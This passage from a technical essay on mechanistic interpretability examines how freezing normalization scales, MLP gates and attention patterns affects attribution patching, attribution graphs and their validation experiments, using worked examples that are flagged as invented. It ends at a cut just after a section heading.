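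More surprisingly, removing normalization did not improve attribution patching's estimates on average. Nanda had partly blamed normalization for the method's poor estimates when the patch replaces the whole residual stream. If normalization were the main cause, the estimates should improve without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts for indirect object identification, comparing GPT-2 small without normalization with the control. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

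They concluded that other nonlinear parts must be limiting the method. This is plausible, but the new model differs from the old one in more than its lack of normalization. Further training changed its weights, and its attention layers and MLPs may now do work that normalization used to do. Removing one source of error can also have little visible effect while larger ones remain. The result still counts against the idea that freezing the scale is enough to repair gradient estimates for the whole stream.

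### Sign, ranking and size

Researchers can use Rushing and Nanda's formula to work out which conclusions a frozen scale can support. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and a researcher removes one component at a time from the final stream. The numbers below are invented, except for the ratio of 1.02, which Rushing and Nanda use as an example.

| Component | Frozen contribution | S/S′ | Predicted change | True change |
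|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.02 | −3.0 | −2.86 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.02 | −1.0 | −0.82 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.00 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.02 | −0.1 | +0.10 |

A large contribution keeps its sign when the normalization scale is allowed to change. Removing a component that helps the correct token lowers that token's logit as long as the component's share of the logit is greater than the percentage by which the scale falls. Here the scale falls by about 2%, so any contribution above about 0.2 keeps its sign. Component D is below that limit, and removing it raises the logit. The limit is higher for components whose removal shortens the stream a lot, and for experiments that remove many components together.

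Freezing the normalization scale preserves the ranking of components when the gaps between their effects are wide. A stays at the top, but B and C change places because removing B changes the scale and removing C doesn't. Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit studies are fairly safe because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large percentage error leaves the important ones at the top. They add that components near the cut-off could be wrongly included or excluded. Confidence neurons are a worse case because they can matter a good deal and still rank near the bottom when the scale is frozen.

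Effect sizes are the least reliable part of these predictions. The error for B is 0.18, more than a fifth of the true change, even though the scale moved by only 2%. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization also contributes to size errors in their local replacement models. For the final layer, a researcher can correct the size by recomputing one number, S′, from the altered stream. Earlier layers are harder to correct because a change in scale there alters the inputs of attention heads and MLPs, whose outputs then change the stream again.

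## Gates, switched-off features and multiplied terms

An MLP has far more quantities to freeze than a normalization layer, because each of its thousands of hidden units has its own gate. On a given prompt, some gates are open, some are shut and, with smoother activation functions, many are partly open. A frozen explanation holds every gate at the value it had on that prompt. ReLU is the easiest case to analyse because its gates are either open or shut.

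### Linear regions

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units:

y = 2 · ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(2b − a)

A unit is on when the expression in its brackets is positive. For each on/off pattern, the network is an ordinary linear function:

| Units on | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | b < a < 2b | a |
| First only | a > b and a ≥ 2b | 2a − 2b |
| Second only | a ≤ b and a < 2b | 2b − a |
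| Neither | 2b ≤ a ≤ b | 0 |

At a = 3 and b = 2, both units are on and the output is 3. Raising b lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, so a frozen explanation attributes the whole output to a and none to b. This is exactly right while both units stay on. With a at 3, b can take any value between 1.5 and 3 without changing the output.

Outside the region, the frozen-gate prediction is badly wrong. Removing b switches the second unit off and raises the output from 3 to 6. With the gates frozen, the second unit would contribute −3, which no ReLU can output, so the predicted output would stay at 3. The full gradient gives the same wrong prediction because it equals the frozen gradient in a ReLU network.

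*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves more generally that a network with N hidden units, whose activation function has k straight pieces, has at most k^N configurations. ReLU has two pieces, so two units give at most four configurations and a hundred units give at most about 10³⁰. The inputs that share a configuration form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

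Because the regions are convex, if two inputs have the same on/off pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them, and the same linear function applies to all of them. A researcher can therefore check whether a frozen explanation carries over to a second input by comparing the two inputs' on/off patterns. This check does not work for attention patterns and normalization scales, because they change continuously. It is also of little use if the regions are so small that realistic inputs rarely share one.

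*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes these regions as the basic units for interpreting a network. It predicts that their boundaries reflect boundaries between meanings, and that the regions determine where a direction representing a feature is within its normal range. If that's right, a frozen explanation tends to fail where the input's meaning changes, and researchers often want to compare inputs with different meanings.

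### Gates that vary continuously

SiLU and GELU have no regions where freezing is exact, because their factors change with every change in the input. But a factor that is close to 1 can't change much as its input grows. If the factors are frozen at x = 2 and x then rises to 3, GELU's output is about 2% too low and SiLU's about 8% too low. The factors change faster near zero, where SiLU's drops from 0.73 at x = 1 to 0.27 at x = −1. A smooth gate is therefore like a ReLU that changes gradually around zero, and freezing it is fairly safe for units whose inputs stay well away from zero.

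Gated MLPs don't have this safe zone if the researcher freezes the whole gate. In a SwiGLU unit, the frozen factor is Swish(Wx), which keeps growing with its input. When Wx goes from 2 to 4, Swish(Wx) rises from 1.76 to 3.93.

Suppose one component of the model supplies all of the gate's input, Wx = 2, and another supplies all of the signal, Zx = 3. The gate's value is 1.76, so the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Freezing the gate credits the second component with the entire 5.28 and the first with none, even though removing the first would set both the gate and the output to zero. This problem in the MLP is analogous to the one with queries and keys in attention.

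### One matrix per token

Freezing every nonlinear factor in a language model turns the whole computation, for one prompt, into a set of matrices. Golden calculates one for each input token and writes the model's final vector as

y = Σ_i J_i · x_i

where x_i is the vector for token i and J_i is its matrix. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns.

This is an algebraic identity, so the only error comes from rounding. One study, which tested models up to a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, found a relative error of about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. A revised version, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used 64-bit numbers on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found an error below 10⁻¹³.

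But many different matrices satisfy the same identity. For a single token with vector x and output y, the matrix

J = y xᵀ / (xᵀx)

also gives exactly y when multiplied by x. Anyone can write it down without looking inside the model. The frozen matrices do contain information about the weights, but accurate reconstruction isn't what shows this.

Freezing can produce more than one matrix that reconstructs the output exactly. In a SwiGLU unit, Golden could have frozen σ(Wx)·Zx instead of Swish(Wx), and let Wx vary. The unit would still be linear and its output exact, but the credit would go to the components that feed the gate. So exact reconstruction doesn't show which of two explanations is right, even for the original input.

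The matrices can still be useful. Golden splits them by singular value decomposition, which finds pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by strength. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". For this prompt, the strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "first", and some of the input directions correspond to "bridge" and "Marin". Unlike a transcoder, the method needs no training, and it took about 20 seconds for an eight-token prompt in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

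Golden also found that a few directions dominate each matrix, and concluded that language models work in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces". The evidence supports this for individual prompts, but each prompt has its own matrices, so a model could use few directions on any one prompt and many across all of them.

In another experiment, Golden used one of the matrices, calculated from the phrase "The Golden Gate", to steer the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Golden applied the matrix to the token vectors of an unrelated prompt and blended the result into a middle layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", the steered model continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", while the unsteered model continued quite differently. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content, which seems fair. But if the matrix had described how the model processes the painting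 prompt, applying it would have changed little. It steered the model because it carried over the content of its original prompt.

Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear, to distinguish them from piecewise linear ReLU networks, because the matrices change a lot even a short distance from the original input. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because real inputs are always whole tokens and there's no obvious need to study the space between them. That would be a good reply to someone interested in tiny perturbations, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens when one word replaces another, because the nearest real alternative is a whole token away.

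*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fits small linear models to GPT-2 Large and tests whether they predict how the final output shifts when something is added at each layer. This is a harder test than exact reconstruction because the algebra doesn't guarantee success. A 32-dimensional linear model matched GPT-2 Large's sensitivity to these additions almost perfectly on tasks such as detecting toxicity and irony.

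### Dividing up a product

The two ways of freezing a SwiGLU unit differ because the unit multiplies two signals, and a product has no natural division into shares. With the numbers from before, where one component supplies Wx = 2 and another supplies Zx = 3, the common conventions give:

| Convention | Component behind the gate | Component behind the signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
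| Freeze σ and halve the gradient | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Full gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Actual loss when removed alone | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the second convention and justify the halving as a way to avoid "spurious doubling". The doubling is spurious if the goal is to divide 5.28 between the components or to measure the effect of removing both together. But removing either one alone also reduces the output by the full 5.28, so the doubling isn't spurious if the goal is to measure each component's individual effect. No set of shares can both add up to the output and match the two individual effects.

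With three factors, the halving rule has a further problem. You and colleagues apply it to

y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃

with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then splits into 6 and 6. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
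|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss when removed, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two cases differ only in where the brackets are, and the function and its gradients are the same in both. You et al. describe the difference in explanations as a failure of implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation.

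Freezing gives the same attributions however the product is bracketed, as long as the researcher always treats the same factor as the signal. If that factor is x₃, it gets all 24, and x₁ and x₂ get nothing, although setting either of them to zero would also reduce the output to zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero divides the credit equally, giving each factor 8 under either bracketing, but this is still far below the 24 by which the output falls when any one factor is removed.

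You and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained networks. Without a softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, the queries, keys and values, and a network can multiply them in either order:

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

They built two networks that differed only in this order, gave them the same weights, and trained them to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The networks were right 85% of the time. They then compared three ways of scoring the pixels: AttnLRP (which uses the halving rule), integrated gradients, and the actual effect of blanking out each pixel in turn.

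| Method | Correlation between the two networks | Correlation with blanking out pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| Blanking out pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.79 means that the two sets of AttnLRP scores were similar but clearly different, even though the networks gave identical answers. The last column shows that AttnLRP's scores had almost no relation to the effect of removing a pixel. Integrated gradients was perfectly consistent between the networks, but its scores tended to go in the opposite direction from the removal effects. A method can therefore pass the invariance test and still fail to predict what removing a pixel does.

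The experiment used a small network with no softmax and didn't include a version with frozen attention, so it doesn't show that freezing would have done better. In a real transformer the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered. One could also argue that an explanation ought to reflect the order of a model's operations. That argument is harder to defend for a SwiGLU unit, which multiplies Wx, σ(Wx) and Zx element by element, because grouping these factors differently changes the shares without changing what the unit does.

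You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as a single unit when passing credit back, but leave the details to future work. They also cite a theoretical result that no method of scoring inputs one at a time can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs, which is a reason to give credit to groups of inputs. Kamath et al. similarly assigned each term in an attention score to a pair of features.

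### Features that are off

A shut gate causes a different kind of loss in attribution graphs, which include only the features that are active on a prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) still builds its graphs this way. This keeps a graph readable when the transcoder has millions of features. But sometimes a model gives an answer because another feature stayed inactive, and the graph omits that feature.

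Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to reply that it doesn't know. When a question is about someone the model has information about, features for known entities suppress these features. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on the Jordan prompt the general features for a user's question add 5 to a "can't answer" feature and the known-entity features subtract 7. The feature's pre-activation is −2, below its threshold of 1, so it is off. It contributes nothing to the output and has no node in the graph, so the −7 edge is missing too. The graph can show how the model got from Jordan to basketball, but not why it answered instead of declining.

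Graphs do show partial suppression. If the known-entity features had subtracted only 2, the "can't answer" feature would still be active at 3, and the graph would include it with an edge of −2. Mazur and colleagues found suppressor features in image-generating models through negative edges of this kind. The graph omits suppression when it switches a feature off completely.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect it matters. Its incoming edges are no harder to calculate than any others, because they add up to its pre-activation even when the pre-activation is below the threshold. It is harder to know which of tens of millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and examining the features active on at least one of the two. They expect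 such contrasting pairs to be important in many future studies.

The method has drawbacks, which they acknowledge. An advantage of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis, but choosing a contrasting prompt requires some idea of what the model might have done instead. Comparing two prompts also can't reveal a feature that is off in both.

They suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In a frozen graph the condition is simple. If h_t is the pre-activation of an inactive feature t, A_{s→t} is the edge from an active feature s, and θ_t is the threshold, then removing s switches t on directly when

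h_t − A_{s→t} > θ_t

In the invented example, if we treat the known-entity features as one, this is −2 + 7 = 5, which is above 1. The search would still miss a feature that either of two independent inhibitors can keep off by itself, because removing only one would leave the feature off.

Looking at connections across many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. The filter that Ameisen and colleagues apply to virtual weights multiplies the weight V between features i and j by a measure of how often they are active together:

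V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of features i and j, and E is the average over a large body of text. The more reliably one feature inhibits another, the less likely this filter is to find the connection. If feature i always shuts off feature j, they are never active together, so E[a_i a_j] is zero and the connection drops out of the ranking.

### Thresholds that can still switch

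Defenders of transcoder graphs can reply that features in a local replacement model can still turn on and off, because each one keeps its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues note that these thresholds are the only nonlinear parts left, and that perturbing the replacement model can turn on features that were off. If someone removes the known-entity features and reruns the model, the "can't answer" feature from the example rises to 5 and can push the output towards an apology. Golden's matrices cannot represent this change because they fix every gate.

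Thresholds also affect how the model does arithmetic. Suppose a single feature detected every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Its pre-activation would be the sum of one contribution from each digit, so its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two were both above the threshold, at least one of the other two would be as well, and the feature would fire on a wrong sum. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain why the model needs an intermediate step, in which features respond to particular pairs such as 6 and 9.

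Such a feature must activate only when both digits are present, and its threshold enforces this. Suppose a 6 and a 9 each contribute 3 and the threshold is 4. Together they give an activation of 6, so the feature is on. If the edges were a linear formula, removing the 6 would halve the activation to 3. In the replacement model, the activation drops to zero because 3 is below the threshold. The graph shows the right inputs and contributions, but a reader who only adds up the edges will miss that neither digit is enough alone.

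So the defence works only if a researcher runs the perturbed replacement model rather than just reading the graph. Even then, the replacement model uses the transcoder's thresholds, so its features may not switch at the same points as the original gates, particularly after an unusual perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could have learned a different function even if it has no error on its training text. The error terms also stay fixed, so those recorded on the Jordan prompt keep their values even after a researcher has made the replacement model treat Jordan as an unknown name.

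## Do the tests used on frozen explanations test them?

Researchers usually check an attribution graph by changing a feature inside the model and seeing whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. If they freeze attention patterns both in the graph and in the experiment, this check can't detect errors caused by freezing them.

In the running example, the single attention head has an attention weight of 0.881 at x = 2. With the weight frozen at that value, the predicted output at x = −2 is −1.762, while the real head returns −0.238. But a researcher who tests the prediction by changing x to −2 with the weight still held at 0.881 will measure exactly −1.762, so the prediction will pass even though it is more than seven times the real output.

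### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues perturb features in the original model. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, adding the change to the residual stream at each of them could count part of it twice. For example, the MLP in layer 3 may react to what the feature wrote in layer 2, so the model would already produce part of the layer-3 change. Over many layers, the excess could become large.

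They avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and store its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers and work out what each MLP output in that range would be if the feature had a different activation.
3. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these altered values and the attention patterns fixed at their stored ones. MLPs after the range respond as usual.

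If the feature is in layer 1 and the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 will respond to the change. But the experimenter has set the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, which overwrites some or all of what the layer-3 feature would have passed on. The measured effect therefore depends on where the range ends. For the features that respond to "Analytics" in the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range would overwrite the intermediate features that carry the signal.

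In their case studies, they tried several end layers for each group of features and reported the one that suppressed the answer most. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can affect the answer at all, but it will tend to overestimate the size of the effect because it selects the largest of several measurements.

Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range one layer at a time, so the change can spread through them. It captures more of a feature's effect, but errors can cascade because it encodes and decodes the features repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for validation because limiting indirect effects makes it easier to check particular edges.

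### Predictions that can't fail

With attention patterns frozen, steering hardly tests a direct edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input.

The invented three-feature graph shows why. Halving F1 takes 1.5 out of a fixed sum, so F3's pre-activation must fall from 4.5 to 3.0, apart from any change in the normalization scale. An experiment with frozen attention can't produce 2.16, the value when the head's attention could change.

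The graph also predicts that the logit will fall from 4.0 to 2.6. This could be wrong, because the model's real MLP may not react to the smaller input as feature F3 does. Ameisen and colleagues say that these knock-on effects are what their experiments really test. If the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, the effect on B comes "for free", and only the effects on C and the word are informative.

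Some of their results are informative in this sense. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 also suppressed the later features for the answer's final digit but left those for its rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the same tens digit as the right answer, 95, and the same final digit as 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

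A missing edge can also be an informative prediction. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words about sport and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on "basketball" and a much smaller one on the other group. The experiment could have revealed a link through MLPs that the graph had missed, but not one that works by changing where heads attend, so it couldn't have shown that the graph was wrong to omit a link of that second kind.

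### How well the graphs predicted perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts and recorded how much the output distribution changed. A feature's influence in the graph, counting paths of any length, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the strength of the feature's activation. The direct edge could have predicted the change just as well, so this result is evidence that the multi-step paths carry information about a feature's effect on the output.

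They then tested pairs of features. They applied constrained patching to each source feature over three layers, starting with the feature's own layer, and measured the relative change in the activation of later features. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence and the measured change averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts.

A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would be the same if every predicted effect were ten times too large. The influence scores also have no sign, so the comparison used the absolute size of each change, and a graph that predicted an increase where there was a decrease would score no worse. The correlation also pools direct effects, which were nearly guaranteed to match the predictions, with knock-on effects that could have failed to match, so 0.72 probably overstates the agreement for the knock-on effects.

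The most demanding test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model. The researchers applied the same perturbation to both at one token position and compared the resulting changes in their internal states. In some runs they perturbed an earlier feature, which they consider most realistic, and in others they added a random direction or the direction that a feature reads. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

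These two figures fit together. Let c be the cosine similarity and r the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one. If we measure the squared error relative to the squared length of the true change, then

error = r² − 2rc + 1

A prediction of no change at all has r = 0 and an error of 1. With c = 0.8, the error depends on r as follows:

| Predicted length ÷ true length | Error |
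|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5.20 |

We would therefore expect an error of 0.4 if the replacement model gets the size of the change about right and its direction somewhat wrong. But if a prediction has that same direction and is twice as long as it should be, it does worse than predicting no change.

The discrepancies compounded over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in direction as gradual and the loss in magnitude as potentially "catastrophic". Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activations better but had worse errors in magnitude, so good reconstruction doesn't imply good predictions of a perturbation's effects. Per-layer transcoders had similar accuracy in direction and a smaller error one layer later, but the errors grew slightly faster after that in the largest ones.

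For these measurements the researchers froze attention patterns in both the original model and the replacement, so the figures of 0.8 and 0.4 don't measure errors from frozen attention. The errors they found come from other sources, such as the transcoders and the frozen normalization scales, which they suspect of causing much of the error in size. A comparison with the unrestricted model would probably have found larger discrepancies, though not certainly, because errors from different frozen quantities can partly cancel.

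Ameisen and colleagues note that these results seem to conflict with the success of their case studies. Part of the explanation is surely that the case studies were a less demanding test. The researchers perturbed groups of features together, looked mainly at the direction of the effects, and chose the range of layers that worked best. They call this validation "very coarse" and say that a graph should ideally predict the effect of perturbing any feature at any layer on any other feature.

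### Steering past zero

If the effect sizes in a graph were accurate, removing a feature would lower the output by about that feature's share. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value before the model's prediction changed meaningfully. In the acronym example, setting the "say _A" feature to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect on the answer. They needed −5 times to see a clear effect, which is a change six times as large as removing the feature.

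They suspect that features do play the roles shown in the graph but that their interventions capture those roles incompletely. This feature influenced the answer indirectly and was the only one in its group, whereas the "say D_" group had six. That explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that the model compensates for small changes or that the graph overstates the feature's importance. An experiment at −5 shows that a large enough change to the feature can move the answer in the expected direction, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

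Large steering factors are also common in work with open tools. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making and testing attribution graphs. In one demonstration, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its graph had features for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". The researchers multiplied these features by −4 and set features for California, which they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

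The result is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. It's weak evidence about the graph's numbers, because none of the factors came from the graph and the experiment changed both sets of features at once.

### What other heads do when they are free

Kamath and colleagues wanted to know what determines attention patterns, so they couldn't freeze all of them. Their experiment on the "Aunt Sally" prompt therefore allows a comparison between results with and without freezing, which most studies of attribution graphs don't. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to alter more than twice as many heads when the other heads' attention patterns could change in response as when those patterns were frozen.

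They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts doing so. Other researchers have called this the hydra effect. Freezing the later heads prevents it. Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study of this hypothesis for later, and the head counts alone don't show that each replacement head was copying "Sally" as the original heads had.

Whatever the explanation, freezing made this intervention look stronger than it was. Someone who used the frozen experiment to decide how many heads to edit would have edited too few, and the unfrozen model would still have output "Sally".

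Freezing can also make an intervention look weaker. The S-Inhibition Heads that Wang and colleagues found affect the answer by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so a test that froze the Name Movers' attention patterns would have missed that effect. A frozen test overstates the effect of a change when the frozen parts would have compensated for it, and understates the effect when they would have passed it on. We therefore can't correct the results by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

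### The search for an independent check

No published study seems to have scored the numerical predictions of attribution graphs against the same interventions run with attention frozen and with attention free. Kamath and colleagues' observation comes from a footnote about one prompt and compares numbers of heads rather than the accuracy of predictions.

The standard software, a library by Hanna and colleagues, uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and a version for direct effects. Hanna and colleagues don't say in their paper whether attention patterns stay frozen by default during an intervention. If a study reports only that it used the library's interventions, readers can't tell whether it measured a total effect or one that bypasses attention patterns.

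Mazur and colleagues came closer to testing frozen explanations in their work on image generation. They point out that a perturbation of the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, so they removed single features from the original FLUX.1 model. For 86 target features, they compared the measured effect with the graph's prediction. The targets came from their case studies, but they didn't hand-pick the pairs of features within each graph. This design avoids the circularity, but it compares only the absolute sizes of effects, and a mismatch could come from frozen attention, frozen scales or the transcoders.

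Researchers can also test the method on a task whose circuit is already known. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and applied them to the greater-than task, where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Earlier studies had worked out the circuit for this task by other means, so a graph could be checked against their findings. This check is only as good as the earlier account of the circuit, and well-understood circuits tend to come from simple tasks in small models.

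### Frozen and full gradients under the same test

Li and Subramani compared circuits from a frozen gradient with circuits from a full one, in an experiment that did not freeze the rest of the model. They studied six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their frozen-gradient method, a version of RelP, held attention patterns constant, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had not done in their own experiments. The full-gradient method, EAP-IG, freezes nothing and averages the gradient over five points between two prompts.

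They set each circuit's outputs to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. A circuit's necessity is this drop minus the drop from zeroing a random set with the same size and mix of parts, divided by the original accuracy. Its specificity gap is how much more accuracy on a task drops from zeroing that task's circuit than from zeroing another task's circuit.

| | RelP (frozen) | EAP-IG (full gradient) |
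|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and MLP blocks | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Necessity, single neurons | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 5.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Specificity gap, single neurons | 26.8 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and whole MLP blocks, the frozen gradient looks much worse, because removing its circuits did little more damage than removing random parts. But EAP-IG's specificity gap was small. Removing a circuit it found for another task hurt performance about as much as removing the one it found for the task being tested. Its circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks (more than 90% in the Gemma 2 models), which a model probably needs for almost any task. A circuit can therefore score high on necessity without explaining anything specific to the task.

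For neurons, the two methods were nearly equal on both measures, which is mildly reassuring about freezing for finding important neurons. The methods differ in more than freezing, though, because EAP-IG also averages over several points and takes its gradients on different inputs. The experiment also tests only which parts a method selects, not the sizes of the effects it predicts.

### Circuits that differ from prompt to prompt

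Li and Subramani also asked whether a circuit found on one example of a task applies to others. They kept the parts that appeared in at least half of the single-example circuits and measured how much of a typical circuit those parts covered. For heads and MLP blocks, median coverage was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was about 4% with either method.

Attribution graphs use features, which researchers hope will be more stable than neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in the smaller Gemma 2 with features from sparse autoencoders. The shared features covered 17% of a typical circuit, compared with 9% for neurons, and one task, addition, accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't test transcoders, so the finding may not carry over exactly to attribution graphs.

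In indirect object identification, removing the 256 features that the examples shared left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features of each individual example cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between sentences. If the same is true of attribution graphs, a successful test on one prompt is weak evidence about the graph for another, and 20 prompts is a small sample.

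However, different circuits may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only requires copying an earlier sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Several circuits can therefore pass the same test, so passing it doesn't single out one of them as the explanation.

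Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the test can be too easy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even if the circuit includes only one of them. Keeping only the circuit's own connections gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points lower. This matters for attribution graphs because their main claims are about edges. Removing a feature and checking the output tests whether the feature matters, so a graph with the right features but the wrong edges could pass.

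Scores also depend on what a test removes and what replaces it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. The circuit's score changed when the test removed connections instead of components, and was systematically lower when the replacement values came from individual altered prompts instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The same circuit could have looked excellent or poor depending on choices that researchers often treat as technical details.

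### Moving a component to a new prompt

A stricter test of a component's supposed role is to move its activation into another prompt and check whether it plays the same role there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran this test on attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The heads had already passed the usual tests. Removing them damaged a task, a simple classifier could read task information from them, and restoring their activations repaired much of the damage.

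In Qwen 2.5, for example, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 when the task was adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. These results could be read as evidence that this head determines which operation the model performs.

Quirke then moved the heads' activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. This doesn't confirm the heads' role, because moving activations between two prompts that asked for the same operation produced a larger rise, 1.338. The heads had carried over general context rather than the instruction to add.

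Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer of an operation in any of those. The method did detect transferable states in some cases where other evidence showed they existed. Quirke notes that untested heads or other parts of the models may still hold such states.

The Dallas experiment is also a transfer test, since the California features came from another prompt, and the transfer succeeded. Controls like Quirke's could strengthen it. The California features might represent the state or only promote the word "Sacramento". Inserting them into a prompt that asks for a state's largest city would help distinguish these possibilities, because features that represent California should lead to "Los Angeles".

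### A test that could fail

A fair test of a frozen graph would use the graph to make predictions and then let the whole model respond:

1. Choose the prompts, pairs of features and sizes of change before running anything, and include pairs that the graph doesn't connect.
2. Predict the change in each target from the frozen graph, with its sign and size.
3. Make the change in the original model with everything free to respond.
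4. Repeat the run with attention patterns frozen, with normalization scales frozen, and with both frozen, to find out where the error comes from.

Suppose that halving F1 in the three-feature graph also shortens the residual stream, so that normalization makes everything F3 reads 5% stronger. The graph predicts a pre-activation of 3.0. The four runs, with invented numbers, would give:

| Attention pattern | Normalization scale | F3's pre-activation | Prediction minus result |
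|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 3.00 | 0 |
| Frozen | Free | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| Free | Frozen | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Free | Free | 2.27 | 0.73 |

Freezing attention causes most of the error, and freezing the scale offsets a little of it. If the two errors had been closer in size, the graph would have passed a test with nothing frozen, even though it was wrong about both quantities. The separate errors add up to 0.69, so 0.04 of the total comes from their interaction.

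Transcoder errors need a separate comparison. A researcher can freeze attention patterns and scales in both the replacement model and the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did for attention, and compare the two. Any remaining difference comes from replacing the MLPs, including the transcoder errors that the replacement model holds constant.

The results also need baselines. A graph should at least predict the effects of interventions better than a prediction of no change, and it ought to do better than the full gradient, which takes no more computation. Each intervention needs a handful of forward passes, which is very little computation compared with training the transcoders.

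### Why freeze anything in a test

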